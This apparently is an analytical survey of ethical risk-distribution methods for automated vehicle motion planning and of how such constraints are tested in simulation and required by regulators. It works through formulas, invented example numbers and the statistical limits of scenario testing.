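2. Sort them into four validity levels. A trajectory in the top level must, among other things, keep risk below a cap, $R_{\max}$.
3. Keep only the highest level that contains any trajectories, and score those. In the top level, the cost function adds up risk, discomfort and lost progress. In lower levels it counts only risk.
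4. Drive the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then start again.

Because the cap comes before the scoring, saving time cannot justify a pass that exceeds it while the car could stay behind the cyclist. The risk part of the cost function then combines four more principles. For $n$ road users they are:

| Principle | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i$ | Low average risk |
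| Equality | $J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$ | Similar risks for everyone |
| Maximin | $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^\gamma$, with $\gamma\ge1$ | A milder worst injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$, with $0\le r_i<1$ | Less protection for those who create the danger |

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The maximin term again raises the problem of collisions that are possible but very unlikely. A bell curve never reaches zero, so some collision is possible on almost any trajectory, and the designer must decide how unlikely a collision has to be before the planner ignores it.

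The responsibility score $r_i$ is higher for a person who could be in the collision only by breaking a traffic rule. The planner checks this with reachable sets. Motor vehicles always get a small score because their mass endangers others, and so does a driver who runs into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the score will discourage pedestrians from stepping out just because they know the car will stop.

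They say that using the weight $w_B$ twice prevents the planner from endangering a responsible person for no benefit. But the formula as printed divides $J_B$ by the number of road users, $n$, but not $J_R$. With four road users, anyone whose $r_i$ exceeds 0.25 contributes a negative amount to these two terms, so the planner would improve its score by increasing that person's risk. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would fix this.

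### A car between a truck and a cyclist

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes an automated car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk, and moving left increases the passenger's, because the truck is much heavier than the car. The table adds invented numbers to this example, in serious injuries per billion passes, and omits the truck driver, whom the car is unlikely to hurt.

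| Car's position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Average ($J_B$) | Difference ($J_E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Slightly right of centre | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Centre | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Close to the truck | 12 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

The position with the lowest total risk puts nine-tenths of that risk on the cyclist. A cap of 8 for each person rules out the first and last positions. Of the remaining two, the position slightly right of centre has the lower total, and it reduces the cyclist's risk from 9 to 7. The cap has no further effect once everyone is below it.

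An equality term can move the car further. If this term has the same weight as the average, the centre has the lowest cost, at 6, compared with 8.5 for the position slightly to the right. The car stays close to the cyclist if the equality weight is less than a tenth of the weight on the average, and moves to the centre if it is more than a sixth of that weight.

The equality term can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the cyclist moves over a little, and a new position gives the passenger a risk of 2 and the cyclist a risk of 5. Both are safer than in the position that gives them a risk of 6 each. But with equal weights the new position scores 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 and the other scores 6, so the planner chooses the more dangerous one. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies to this formula whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, because raising the safest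 person's risk then lowers the weighted sum of these two terms.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios from cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and some were written by hand to be dangerous. The researchers left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

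Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison covers the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ego vehicle's risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users had significantly lower risks under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, although they still faced higher risks than the others because a collision would hurt them more.

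These risks are the planner's own estimates. In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the planner redistributes estimated risk, but weak evidence that it prevents injuries to the most vulnerable road users. By February 2023 the software had run only in simulation, and road tests in a research vehicle were to follow, according to the team's university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023).

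Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, question whose estimate of risk the planner should use. They point out that an automated car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have exact positions for both vehicles, while the other driver does not know it is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the automated car's movements. It can minimise the risk as estimated from the car's perspective, from other road users' perspective, or as an average of the two.

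Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these versions in 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging points and on a highway. Compared with using only the ego vehicle's perspective, the average raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Considering only the other road users gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the ego vehicle. In one merging scenario, the ego vehicle took a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger one.

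The researchers had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand because models of it are still at an early stage. They measured success by estimated risk, as Geisslinger and colleagues mostly did.

### Weighing claims on the vehicle

A planner can weight risk unequally, giving some people stronger claims to protection than others. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* for situations in which every action leads to harm or a broken traffic rule. Each road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger if a collision would hurt that person more. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects whom the public thinks the car should protect. In their illustration, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians and young passengers.

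A "moral profile" then determines how the car uses the claims and ranks. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest rank unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone of higher rank at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold, such as 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.8 m/s for a vehicle occupant in a frontal crash.

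Evans and colleagues calculate what happens when a car must hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall:

| Car's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic profile protects them. The egoistic profile protects the pedestrian, who would also be at severe risk. At the lower speed, neither risk is severe, and the altruistic profile protects the pedestrian while the egoistic profile protects the passengers. The altruistic profile therefore leaves the pedestrian unprotected at the higher speed, when being hit is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues note many possible compromises between the two profiles.

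Their ranking by age also conflicts with the rules of the German ethics commission on automated driving, which forbid distinctions based on age, gender or physical condition. They suggest that ranking only types of road user by vulnerability might satisfy the commission.

In a later version, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, extend the weights to ordinary driving. The penalty for moving closer to a road user increases with the weight of that person's claim, so the car slows down or leaves more room. When a collision is unavoidable, one option is to minimise the weighted sum of expected harms:

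$$\min_a \sum_i w_i\,h_i(a)$$

where $h_i(a)$ is the expected harm to person $i$ if the car takes action $a$. This allows small harms to many people to outweigh a grave harm to one, although the 2020 article opposed adding up different people's claims. A second option penalises unequal harms. A third minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also requires the car to obey the traffic code and not to endanger people who had no part in the situation, such as pedestrians on the pavement. D'Amato and colleagues protected the oncoming driver for a similar reason.

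### Fair shares of the road when nobody is in danger

Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), in *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, apply fairness to situations where no one is in immediate danger of injury. They regard the road as a shared good, because one driver's choice can force another to brake or wait. They adapt the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society should arrange inequalities to benefit its worst-off members.

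Their highway system gives each vehicle a penalty for short gaps, braking, jerky acceleration, lane changes and driving below the preferred speed. It then chooses the manoeuvre that minimises the highest penalty any one vehicle receives. For example, a fast car may approach from behind while the ego vehicle is overtaking a truck. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane, it receives 1 point and the fast car receives 6. If it brakes to fit into a gap on the right, it receives 4 and the fast car receives 1. A planner that considered only the ego vehicle's penalty would stay in the lane, but this system moves over because 4 is less than 6. In another situation, the ego vehicle changes lane so that a car stuck behind a truck can pull out.

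Dietrich and Weisswange chose both situations from recorded highway drives because they illustrated the effect well. These examples show that the method can run on real data, but not how often it would change a car's driving or whether traffic would improve.

The measure of preferred speed also favours impatient drivers. The system assumes that a driver's preferred speed is the highest speed it has seen that car reach. A driver it has seen speeding therefore appears to suffer more behind a law-abiding car, and is more likely to be the worst-off person, whom the ego vehicle must help. Capping the preferred speed at the legal limit would remove part of this advantage.

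### Who chooses the numbers

All these planners are open to the objection that their weights are arbitrary. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published criticism that the principles in the Geisslinger planner can oppose each other, as the average and equality terms do in the truck example. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no single principle is enough, and that society should agree on the weights. For his thesis, Geisslinger derived a set of weights from a survey of people's preferences. But he also cites research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimise overall risk, yet still preferred cars that put their own safety first. Survey answers may therefore depend on whether respondents imagine themselves in the car or on the bicycle.

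Evans and colleagues suggest choosing standard cases, agreeing on the right result in each, and looking for weights that produce those results. People can probably judge a concrete case more easily than a number. However, whoever selects the cases has much of the influence over the weights.

Harm estimates are also uncertain. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the car does not know how its occupants are sitting or how strong another vehicle's structure is, and that crash data come from only a few countries. Geisslinger and colleagues account for errors in predicting other road users' movements, but not for errors in detecting those road users or controlling the car. If the true harm to a cyclist is 50 per cent higher than the model estimates, the position slightly right of centre has a risk of 10.5 instead of 7, and the planner does not detect that this exceeds the cap of 8. A designer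 could lower the cap to about 5.3, but then none of the four positions would qualify and the car would have to drop back.

A cap on each manoeuvre also does not limit the risk a person accumulates. If 200 cars pass a cyclist on each of 250 days a year, and each pass complies with the cap but imposes a risk of 8 in a billion, the cyclist's yearly risk is 4 in 10,000.

### Whether a risk cap is a deontological rule

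A cap for each person resembles a deontological limit because benefits to other people cannot justify exceeding it. The car may not exceed a cyclist's cap even if doing so would save ten thousand passengers a minute each. A cap on total risk would not protect each person in this way, because the car could meet it while concentrating the risk on one person.

However, the cap in the Geisslinger planner is weaker than a hard constraint. If no trajectory meets it, the car may exceed it and choose the trajectory with the lowest risk cost. This is defensible, because the car has to do something, but the cyclist's protection then depends on the weights. Similarly, when every option exceeds Wongpiromsarn's tolerated risk level, the planner compares how far each one exceeds it.

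The risk limit may also be set on consequentialist grounds. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. But a patient normally receives the benefit of a medicine and can refuse to take it, while a cyclist bears a risk so that someone else can arrive sooner, without being asked for consent.

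A defender of the cap can reply that it can be a strict rule for the car even if the people who set it weighed risks against benefits. Speed limits also balance safety against traffic flow, yet a driver may not exceed one whenever the balance seems favourable. Someone who thinks that no benefit to others can justify risk without consent would have to set the cap at zero, and then no car could drive. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety level of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the cap, but expect the public to demand significantly more safety from automated cars.

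## Checking the constraints in simulated scenarios

A cap on the risk to each cyclist is useful only if the planner keeps to it in traffic. To find out whether it does, developers run the planner in simulated scenarios. A scenario is a specified traffic situation, with a road layout, road users and starting states. A test can proceed in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that could break the constraint, such as lane changes or pedestrian crossings.
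2. Decide which parameters to vary, such as the speed of an approaching car, and over what range.
3. Run the planner and log the state of every road user at each time step.
4. Evaluate each condition on the log, to see whether the planner broke it and by how much.
5. Search for parameter values that break a condition.
6. Replay the failures and near misses with other road users behaving differently, to see whether the result depends on one assumption about them.

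### A public set of scenarios

Halder's and Geisslinger's teams took their scenarios from CommonRoad, an open database of recorded and artificial traffic situations. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) explains that each CommonRoad scenario has a road network that marks the drivable areas, fixed and moving obstacles, and one or more planning problems. A planning problem gives a vehicle's initial state and a goal, such as reaching a position within a time limit. In the braking case, the pedestrian and the following car would be moving obstacles. The ego vehicle would start at 15 m/s and might have to reach a point 100 metres ahead within 20 seconds.

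The format also covers vehicle models and cost functions. According to *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a short identifier is enough for another team to reconstruct the same problem and compare its planner fairly.

The choice of scenarios limits which rules a test can check. *PlanNetX* (2024) describes a test on 1,540 CommonRoad scenarios. Some came from recordings of German highways, which did not cover every manoeuvre, so the researchers added artificial ones in which the car ahead braked, the speed limit changed or another car cut in. The scenarios lasted 2.8 hours in total and about 6.5 seconds each on average, which is long enough to test a following distance but too short to test a rule against blocking the road for more than a minute.

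### Joint feasibility at each step

To check joint feasibility, the tester also needs to know the other road users' goals, which a scenario file does not give for obstacles. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* uses CommonRoad scenarios in which every automated vehicle has its own planning problem, with a starting position and speed, a target area and a time limit. A tester could write similar goals for people, such as "reach the far kerb within 15 seconds" for a pedestrian.

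At each time step, the program then applies the joint test. It checks whether all the other road users can still reach their goals, legally and in time, if the ego vehicle follows its planned trajectory. A failure counts against the ego vehicle only if they could all have done so without it.

The time limits affect the result. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s crosses a 7-metre road in 4.7 seconds. If her limit is 30 seconds, cars can keep her waiting for 25 seconds without causing a conflict. If it is 5 seconds, a car that delays her by half a second fails the test. *Automatic Testing* sets generous limits so that the problems it generates have solutions, but a generous limit here would let a car that never gives way pass the test.

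The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the car following the ego vehicle is 12 metres behind and starts braking one second after the ego vehicle does. The log shows that for the first 0.8 seconds after the ego vehicle begins to brake, the follower could still stop in time. After that, a crash is unavoidable, and it happens at 2 seconds. The program therefore detects the conflict 1.2 seconds before impact.

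The conflict began at 0.8 seconds because the follower had not yet braked, not because the ego vehicle did anything new. A tester who looked only for the first "no" in the log would blame the ego vehicle for every inattentive driver behind it. It is fairer to judge each plan when the planner adopts it, based on how other drivers could reasonably be expected to respond.

### Varying the follower's gap and reaction time

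The two obvious parameters to vary in the braking case are the follower's gap and its reaction time, measured from when the ego vehicle begins to brake. With the same speeds and braking as before, the cars collide if the gap in metres is less than 15 times the reaction time in seconds. The last four columns of the table show the difference in speed between the cars at impact.

| Gap | Conflict begins above | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
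|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.53 s | No crash | 29 km/h | 41 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 12 m | 0.80 s | No crash | 25 km/h | 43 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 16 m | 1.07 s | No crash | No crash | 37 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 20 m | 1.33 s | No crash | No crash | 23 km/h | 46 km/h |

A test that only counts collisions would not show that a larger following gap can make a crash worse, even though it never causes a crash that a smaller gap would have avoided. With a two-second reaction time, a vehicle following 8 metres behind hits the ego vehicle while it is still moving, at a relative speed of 41 km/h. A vehicle following 16 metres behind hits it after it has stopped, at 54 km/h.

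With steps of 1 metre and 0.1 seconds, the sweep has 208 runs, and 143 of them end in a collision. The sweep gives a reaction time of 2 seconds the same weight as one of 1 second, so this 69 per cent is not an estimate of how often braking causes a crash. If the constraint requires only that some physically possible response avoid a crash, braking still passes in all 208 runs. If the designer lets the planner assume a reaction within 1 second, braking fails at every gap below 15 metres.

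The gentler plan from the braking case, which passes behind the pedestrian, reduces rear-end collisions from 143 to 24. But it hits a pedestrian who stops in the car's path, so the tester should also replay the runs with that behaviour.

### Recorded and reactive road users

CommonRoad includes scenarios in which other road users interact with the ego vehicle and others in which they follow predetermined trajectories, as *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes. Predetermined trajectories often come from recordings of real traffic, which are realistic, but the recorded road users cannot react to the ego vehicle.

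Suppose a recording shows a car following another at a steady 15 m/s. A tester replaces the front car with the ego vehicle and adds a pedestrian who steps into the road. The ego vehicle brakes, but the recorded follower keeps its speed and hits it at every gap from 8 to 20 metres. A simulated follower that reacts in half a second avoids the crash at all those gaps. The planner did the same thing both times, so the crashes come from replaying the follower's recorded motion and don't show a fault in the planner.

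Recordings can also hide a conflict. Suppose a recorded cyclist braked because a human driver cut in front of her. If the ego vehicle cuts in at the same place a moment later, she will already have slowed down, so the log will show a comfortable gap. On a real road, she would not have braked before the ego vehicle moved over.

Reactive road users remove both errors, but the result then depends on how the tester models their behavior. In *PlanNetX*, the lead cars followed the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The basic model has no reaction delay, so if the following cars also used it, many cut-ins that would alarm a human driver would end without a crash. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, the planner FrenetiX drives the simulated vehicles, so the test shows how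 well the tested planner handles vehicles driven by other software.

*CommonRoad-Game* lets people drive simulated cars in real time alongside the planner, and exports the interactions as CommonRoad scenarios. The drivers react to the planner during the session, but the exported scenario only replays their recorded movements. If a second planner is tested on it, the other cars will repeat the drivers' reactions to the first planner.

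### Random samples and searches for failures

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that some testers choose parameter values using traffic statistics to reproduce normal patterns, while others choose values that create extreme situations likely to reveal defects. It describes the field as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation.

Random sampling supports a statement about how often a planner breaks a rule. If it does so with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in 2,000 independent runs is $(1-p)^{2000}$. This chance is 5 per cent when

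$$p=1-0.05^{1/2000}\approx 0.0015$$

If 2,000 simulated runs produce no violations, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the violation rate is below about 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a fleet making ten million passes a week would break the rule 15,000 times a week. A single violation in the 2,000 runs would raise this upper bound to 0.24 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

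The runs must also be independent. FrenetiX is deterministic, so repeating a run with the same starting state and traffic adds no information. If the 2,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 20 times each, they count as 100 runs and the limit is about 3 per cent.

Even when the runs are independent, the limit applies only to the distribution they came from. A tester who drew gaps between 16 and 20 metres and reaction times between 0.5 and 1 second would never see a rear-end collision in the braking case. The calculated limit would be correct for drivers within those ranges, but would not apply to one following 10 metres behind. CommonRoad mixes recorded scenarios with ones written to be difficult, so finding no violations on it does not directly give a violation rate for public roads.

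A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. In the braking case, it could start with a 20-metre gap and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, which leaves 12.5 metres between the cars when both have stopped. Adding 0.1 seconds to the reaction time reduces this margin by 1.5 metres, so the program keeps increasing the reaction time and finds a crash on the ninth increase. For a rule written in signal temporal logic, the robustness score can serve as the margin.

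Suppose that in only one emergency in 10,000 is the driver behind close enough and slow enough to react that a crash occurs. A random sample of 2,000 emergencies would miss the problem 82 per cent of the time, whereas the search finds it in ten runs. But the search does not show how often such emergencies occur. If it had found no crashes, the 0.15 per cent calculation would not apply, because the program chose each run based on earlier ones. The tester also has to restrict the search to plausible behaviour, or it may report failures that involve unrealistic behaviour, such as the driver behind taking ten seconds to react.

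### Scoring trajectories by the reasons of the people affected

Some requirements cannot be checked with a single pass-or-fail test. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores each trajectory by how well it fits the reasons of everyone with a stake in it. The approach is based on meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

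Their scenario is a version of the double-yellow-line case, adapted from a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind the cyclist. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road 7 metres wide with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. Three people's reasons count:

| Person | Reason | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obeying traffic rules | Crossing into the other lane |
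| Driver | Saving time | Following the cyclist for too long |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | A car that comes too close or follows closely for too long |

Each person gives the trajectory a score between 0 and 1 at every time step. If $F_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average score for trajectory $T$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that person's reasons, the total is

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T)$$

The balance function $B(w)$ is 1 when the weights are equal, falls as they become unequal, and is 0 if anyone has zero weight.

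Suryana and colleagues compared four trajectories for an autonomous vehicle behind a cyclist. Three overtook with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stayed behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass had the highest score and staying behind had the lowest. A high weight on the cyclist favoured the large-gap pass, and a high weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly changed which trajectory scored highest.

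The closest pass ranked first even though the cyclist had a third of the weight, probably because averaging scores over time favours a brief danger over a long annoyance. Coming a metre closer than the cyclist wants reduces her score to 0.82, but only while the car is that close. If this lasts for two seconds of a ten-second trajectory, her average is still 0.96. Following her for five seconds longer than the driver will tolerate reduces the driver's score to 0.37 by the end, and following closely also lowers the cyclist's score. A tester could rule out dangerously close passes by rejecting any trajectory with too little clearance before scoring the rest.

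The balance function gives less protection than it appears to. It depends on the weights but not on the trajectory, so for any given weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number and cannot change which trajectory scores best. If the cyclist's weight is tiny, the planner can still choose the trajectory that is worst for her. If her weight is zero, all four trajectories score zero. The paper's example also seems to contain an error. It gives a balance of 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the printed formula gives 0.40.

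Suryana and colleagues present the result as a way to expose conflicts between reasons, not as approval for breaking traffic law. They acknowledge that their formula allows degrees of legal compliance, while a police officer might treat compliance as all or nothing, and that the framework does not determine the right weights. They also suggest using the framework in reverse to work out which weights would explain a car's trajectory. A regulator could then examine a manufacturer's priorities without seeing its source code.

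### What authorities ask manufacturers to show

The rules the UN forum approved in June 2026 include UN Regulation 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. UN News reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules, and that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

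Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, quotes R185's paragraphs on scenarios. A manufacturer must explain how its scenarios provide "reasonable coverage" of the conditions the vehicle is designed for, and state the metrics and targets it used to judge that coverage. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and system failures such as a broken sensor. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of the simulations, track tests and road tests.

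Manufacturers can largely choose those targets themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance in which the European Commission lists four ways to evaluate coverage: by operating environment, behavioural competency, type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. The Commission adds that none of these is enough alone. In another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, it encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but removes references to statistical methods for setting sample sizes. Under that wording, a manufacturer could present 2,000 runs without a violation and not calculate how high the true violation rate could still be.

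The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is considering more specific tests. The law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the agency's plan to identify "behavioral competencies", or things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Sidley is doubtful because NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule.

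Stillman also reports failures by Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. Its cars repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. They also drove through construction zones at speed, after which Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service. Stillman does not give the causes, which could lie in perception, planning or the rules themselves, but school buses and construction zones are easy to leave out of a scenario set.

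A scenario that represents a school bus as a large stationary obstacle cannot test whether a car stops for the bus's flashing red lights, because the log does not include the lights. A joint feasibility check could also miss a car that drives past the bus, because the car blocks nobody's plan if the children are still on board and the tester has given them no goals. In a construction zone, the road network in the file may still mark a closed lane as drivable, so a car that enters the lane at speed appears to be driving normally.

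Such situations are also rare in a random sample. Suppose one scenario in 5,000 contains a stopped school bus, and the planner never stops for one. A sample of 2,000 scenarios has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such bus, so the planner would probably pass. Testing each competency separately avoids this problem. If the planner stopped correctly in 2,000 varied school-bus scenarios, its failure rate at buses like those would be below about 0.15 per cent. The variety matters because a manufacturer that knows the exact test can tune its software to stop for one bus on one road.

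## Which ethical requirements can be settled by physical facts

A school-bus test can establish whether a car stopped, how quickly, and how far from the bus, but somebody first had to decide that traffic should wait for children who may cross. Kim and colleagues divide ethical assessment similarly. They use an ethical principle to produce a test proposition for an action plan, then use observation to determine whether the proposition is true. In their braking case, which they decide with the autonomy principle, the observations concern speeds, distances and injuries. Their driving cases for the other two principles depend on how people behave.

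Each principle is only a necessary condition for a plan to be ethical. A plan is unethical if its test proposition is false, but it may still be unethical if the proposition is true, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that their three principles are the only ones. They conclude that the driver must brake because not braking fails a test, which assumes that at least one of the two plans is ethical.

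### Two cases that need social facts

Under the generalization principle, the plan $C(a)\Rightarrow_a A(a)$ passes when

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

In words, $a$ can rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while $a$'s reasons still apply and $a$ acts on them.

Suppose a designer programs an automated ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner, even on trips that are not emergencies. The test proposition is

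$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\big(\text{sooner}(x)\Rightarrow_x \text{siren}(x)\big)\wedge \text{sooner}(a)\wedge \text{siren}(a)\Big)$$

If every ambulance did this and other drivers began to ignore sirens, using a siren would no longer save time, so the designer's reason would no longer apply and the proposition would be false. Whether the proposition is true therefore depends on how drivers would react to a practice that does not yet exist, rather than on something an engineer can measure, such as how loud a siren is.

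Kim and colleagues treat a finding that most drivers would ignore the sirens as evidence against the plan, but their formula is more lenient. Suppose a siren saves four minutes now and would save one minute if every ambulance used it on every trip. The plan passes because the siren would still get the ambulance there sooner, although emergency patients would wait three minutes longer than they do now. To reject the plan, the designer would have to decide how much time the siren must still save, or turn to the utility principle.

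The utility principle compares the action with every other permitted one. With the notation simplified, the plan passes when

$$\Diamond_a\,\neg\exists B\,\big(E(B)\wedge u(B)>u(A)\big)$$

In words, $a$ can rationally believe that no permitted alternative $B$ would do more good than $A$. Here $u$ is the expected benefit minus harm of an action when the reasons $C$ apply, summed over everyone affected. $E(B)$ means that $B$ is available in those circumstances and satisfies the other two principles.

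Kim and colleagues apply this to a driver who wants to enter a main road and could do so by moving into the traffic without waiting for a gap. If $C$ stands for these two reasons, the test proposition is

$$\Diamond_a\,\neg\exists B\,\big(E(B)\wedge u(B)>u(\text{push in})\big)$$

In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect others to push in, and they make allowances for it. Where drivers do not expect this, pushing in may cause an accident, so waiting has the higher utility and the proposition is false.

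To see why the custom matters, suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 3 m/s, 12 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². If the other driver expects this and reacts in half a second, the gap never falls below 3.6 metres. If the driver is surprised and takes 1.5 seconds, the cars collide at a relative speed of 21 km/h, even though their initial positions, speeds and brakes are the same as before.

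Popular opinion counts here only as evidence of what drivers will do, so a majority cannot make pushing in right by approving of it. Cameras can record how the custom affects drivers' reaction times, and so help measure the collision risk. But the designer also has to decide how much a driver's fright counts against a minute saved, and recordings cannot settle that. McDonald complains that the theory never explains what utility is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people would rather improve the position of the worst-off person than maximise the total.

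They also cite research suggesting that people may expect machines to follow different norms from humans. A custom that lets human drivers push in may therefore not extend to automated cars.

### The braking case with a dog

In the braking case, the right choice seems to depend on who or what is in the road, as well as on physical facts. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a dog that runs in front of an automated car. The car can hit the dog, swerve towards an oncoming automated car that might make room, or steer off the road.

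Suppose the car can still only brake or drive on, and the distances are the same as in the original case, but driving on would now kill a dog instead of a pedestrian. A dog has no action plans, so hitting it does not violate its autonomy. The choice then falls under the utility principle and depends on how the dog's suffering compares with the danger to the driver behind. The result can change even though the speeds and distances are the same, because the autonomy principle applies only to those who act for reasons.

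A two-year-old chasing a ball is a harder case. She may not have plans in the required sense either, yet few people would accept that her protection depends on adding up benefits. A defender of the theory could count the plans she will form when she is older, but that requires deciding whose plans matter before calculating any stopping distances. The principle protects only ethical plans, so which plans are ethical must also be decided first.

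A crash caused by swerving or leaving the road could injure the people in the cars, so the article's claim that these manoeuvres risk only material damage is doubtful. Crash data could show how often such injuries happen, but not how much risk to people is worth taking to save a dog.

### Measuring a risk and choosing its limit

The autonomy test also does not depend on how likely the driver behind is to escape injury. A designer who finds this too permissive has to set a minimum probability of escape. Experiments can help estimate the probability for a given gap and speed, but they cannot determine whether the minimum should be 50 or 99 per cent.

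Philosophers call the general problem the is-ought gap. On the version that Kim and colleagues adopt, no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. An argument about passing a cyclist therefore needs two kinds of premise:

1. Passing this cyclist at 1 metre carries a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring her.
2. A car may not impose more than a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury on a cyclist to save time.
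3. Therefore, the car may not pass her at 1 metre.

Better measurements could correct the first premise but not supply the second. The braking and acceleration limits in RSS also combine these two kinds of premise.

Recording how closely human drivers pass and copying the average does not establish what the limit ought to be. In their 2019 preprint, Kim and colleagues compare this reasoning to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. Adding the premise "machines ought to behave as people do" would make the argument valid, but the premise is false, because a car that followed it would speed whenever most drivers did.

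Engineering standards also rely on ethical premises. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, aims to eliminate unreasonable risk. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". An engineer can calculate how likely and how severe an injury is, but needs those moral concepts to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

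Choosing a benchmark is also a moral choice. A common proposal is that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, which the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* likens to "average utilitarianism". Suppose automated cars reduced deaths among car occupants from 100 a year to 50 but raised deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 80, so the cars would meet this benchmark, but they would fail one that required that no group become less safe.

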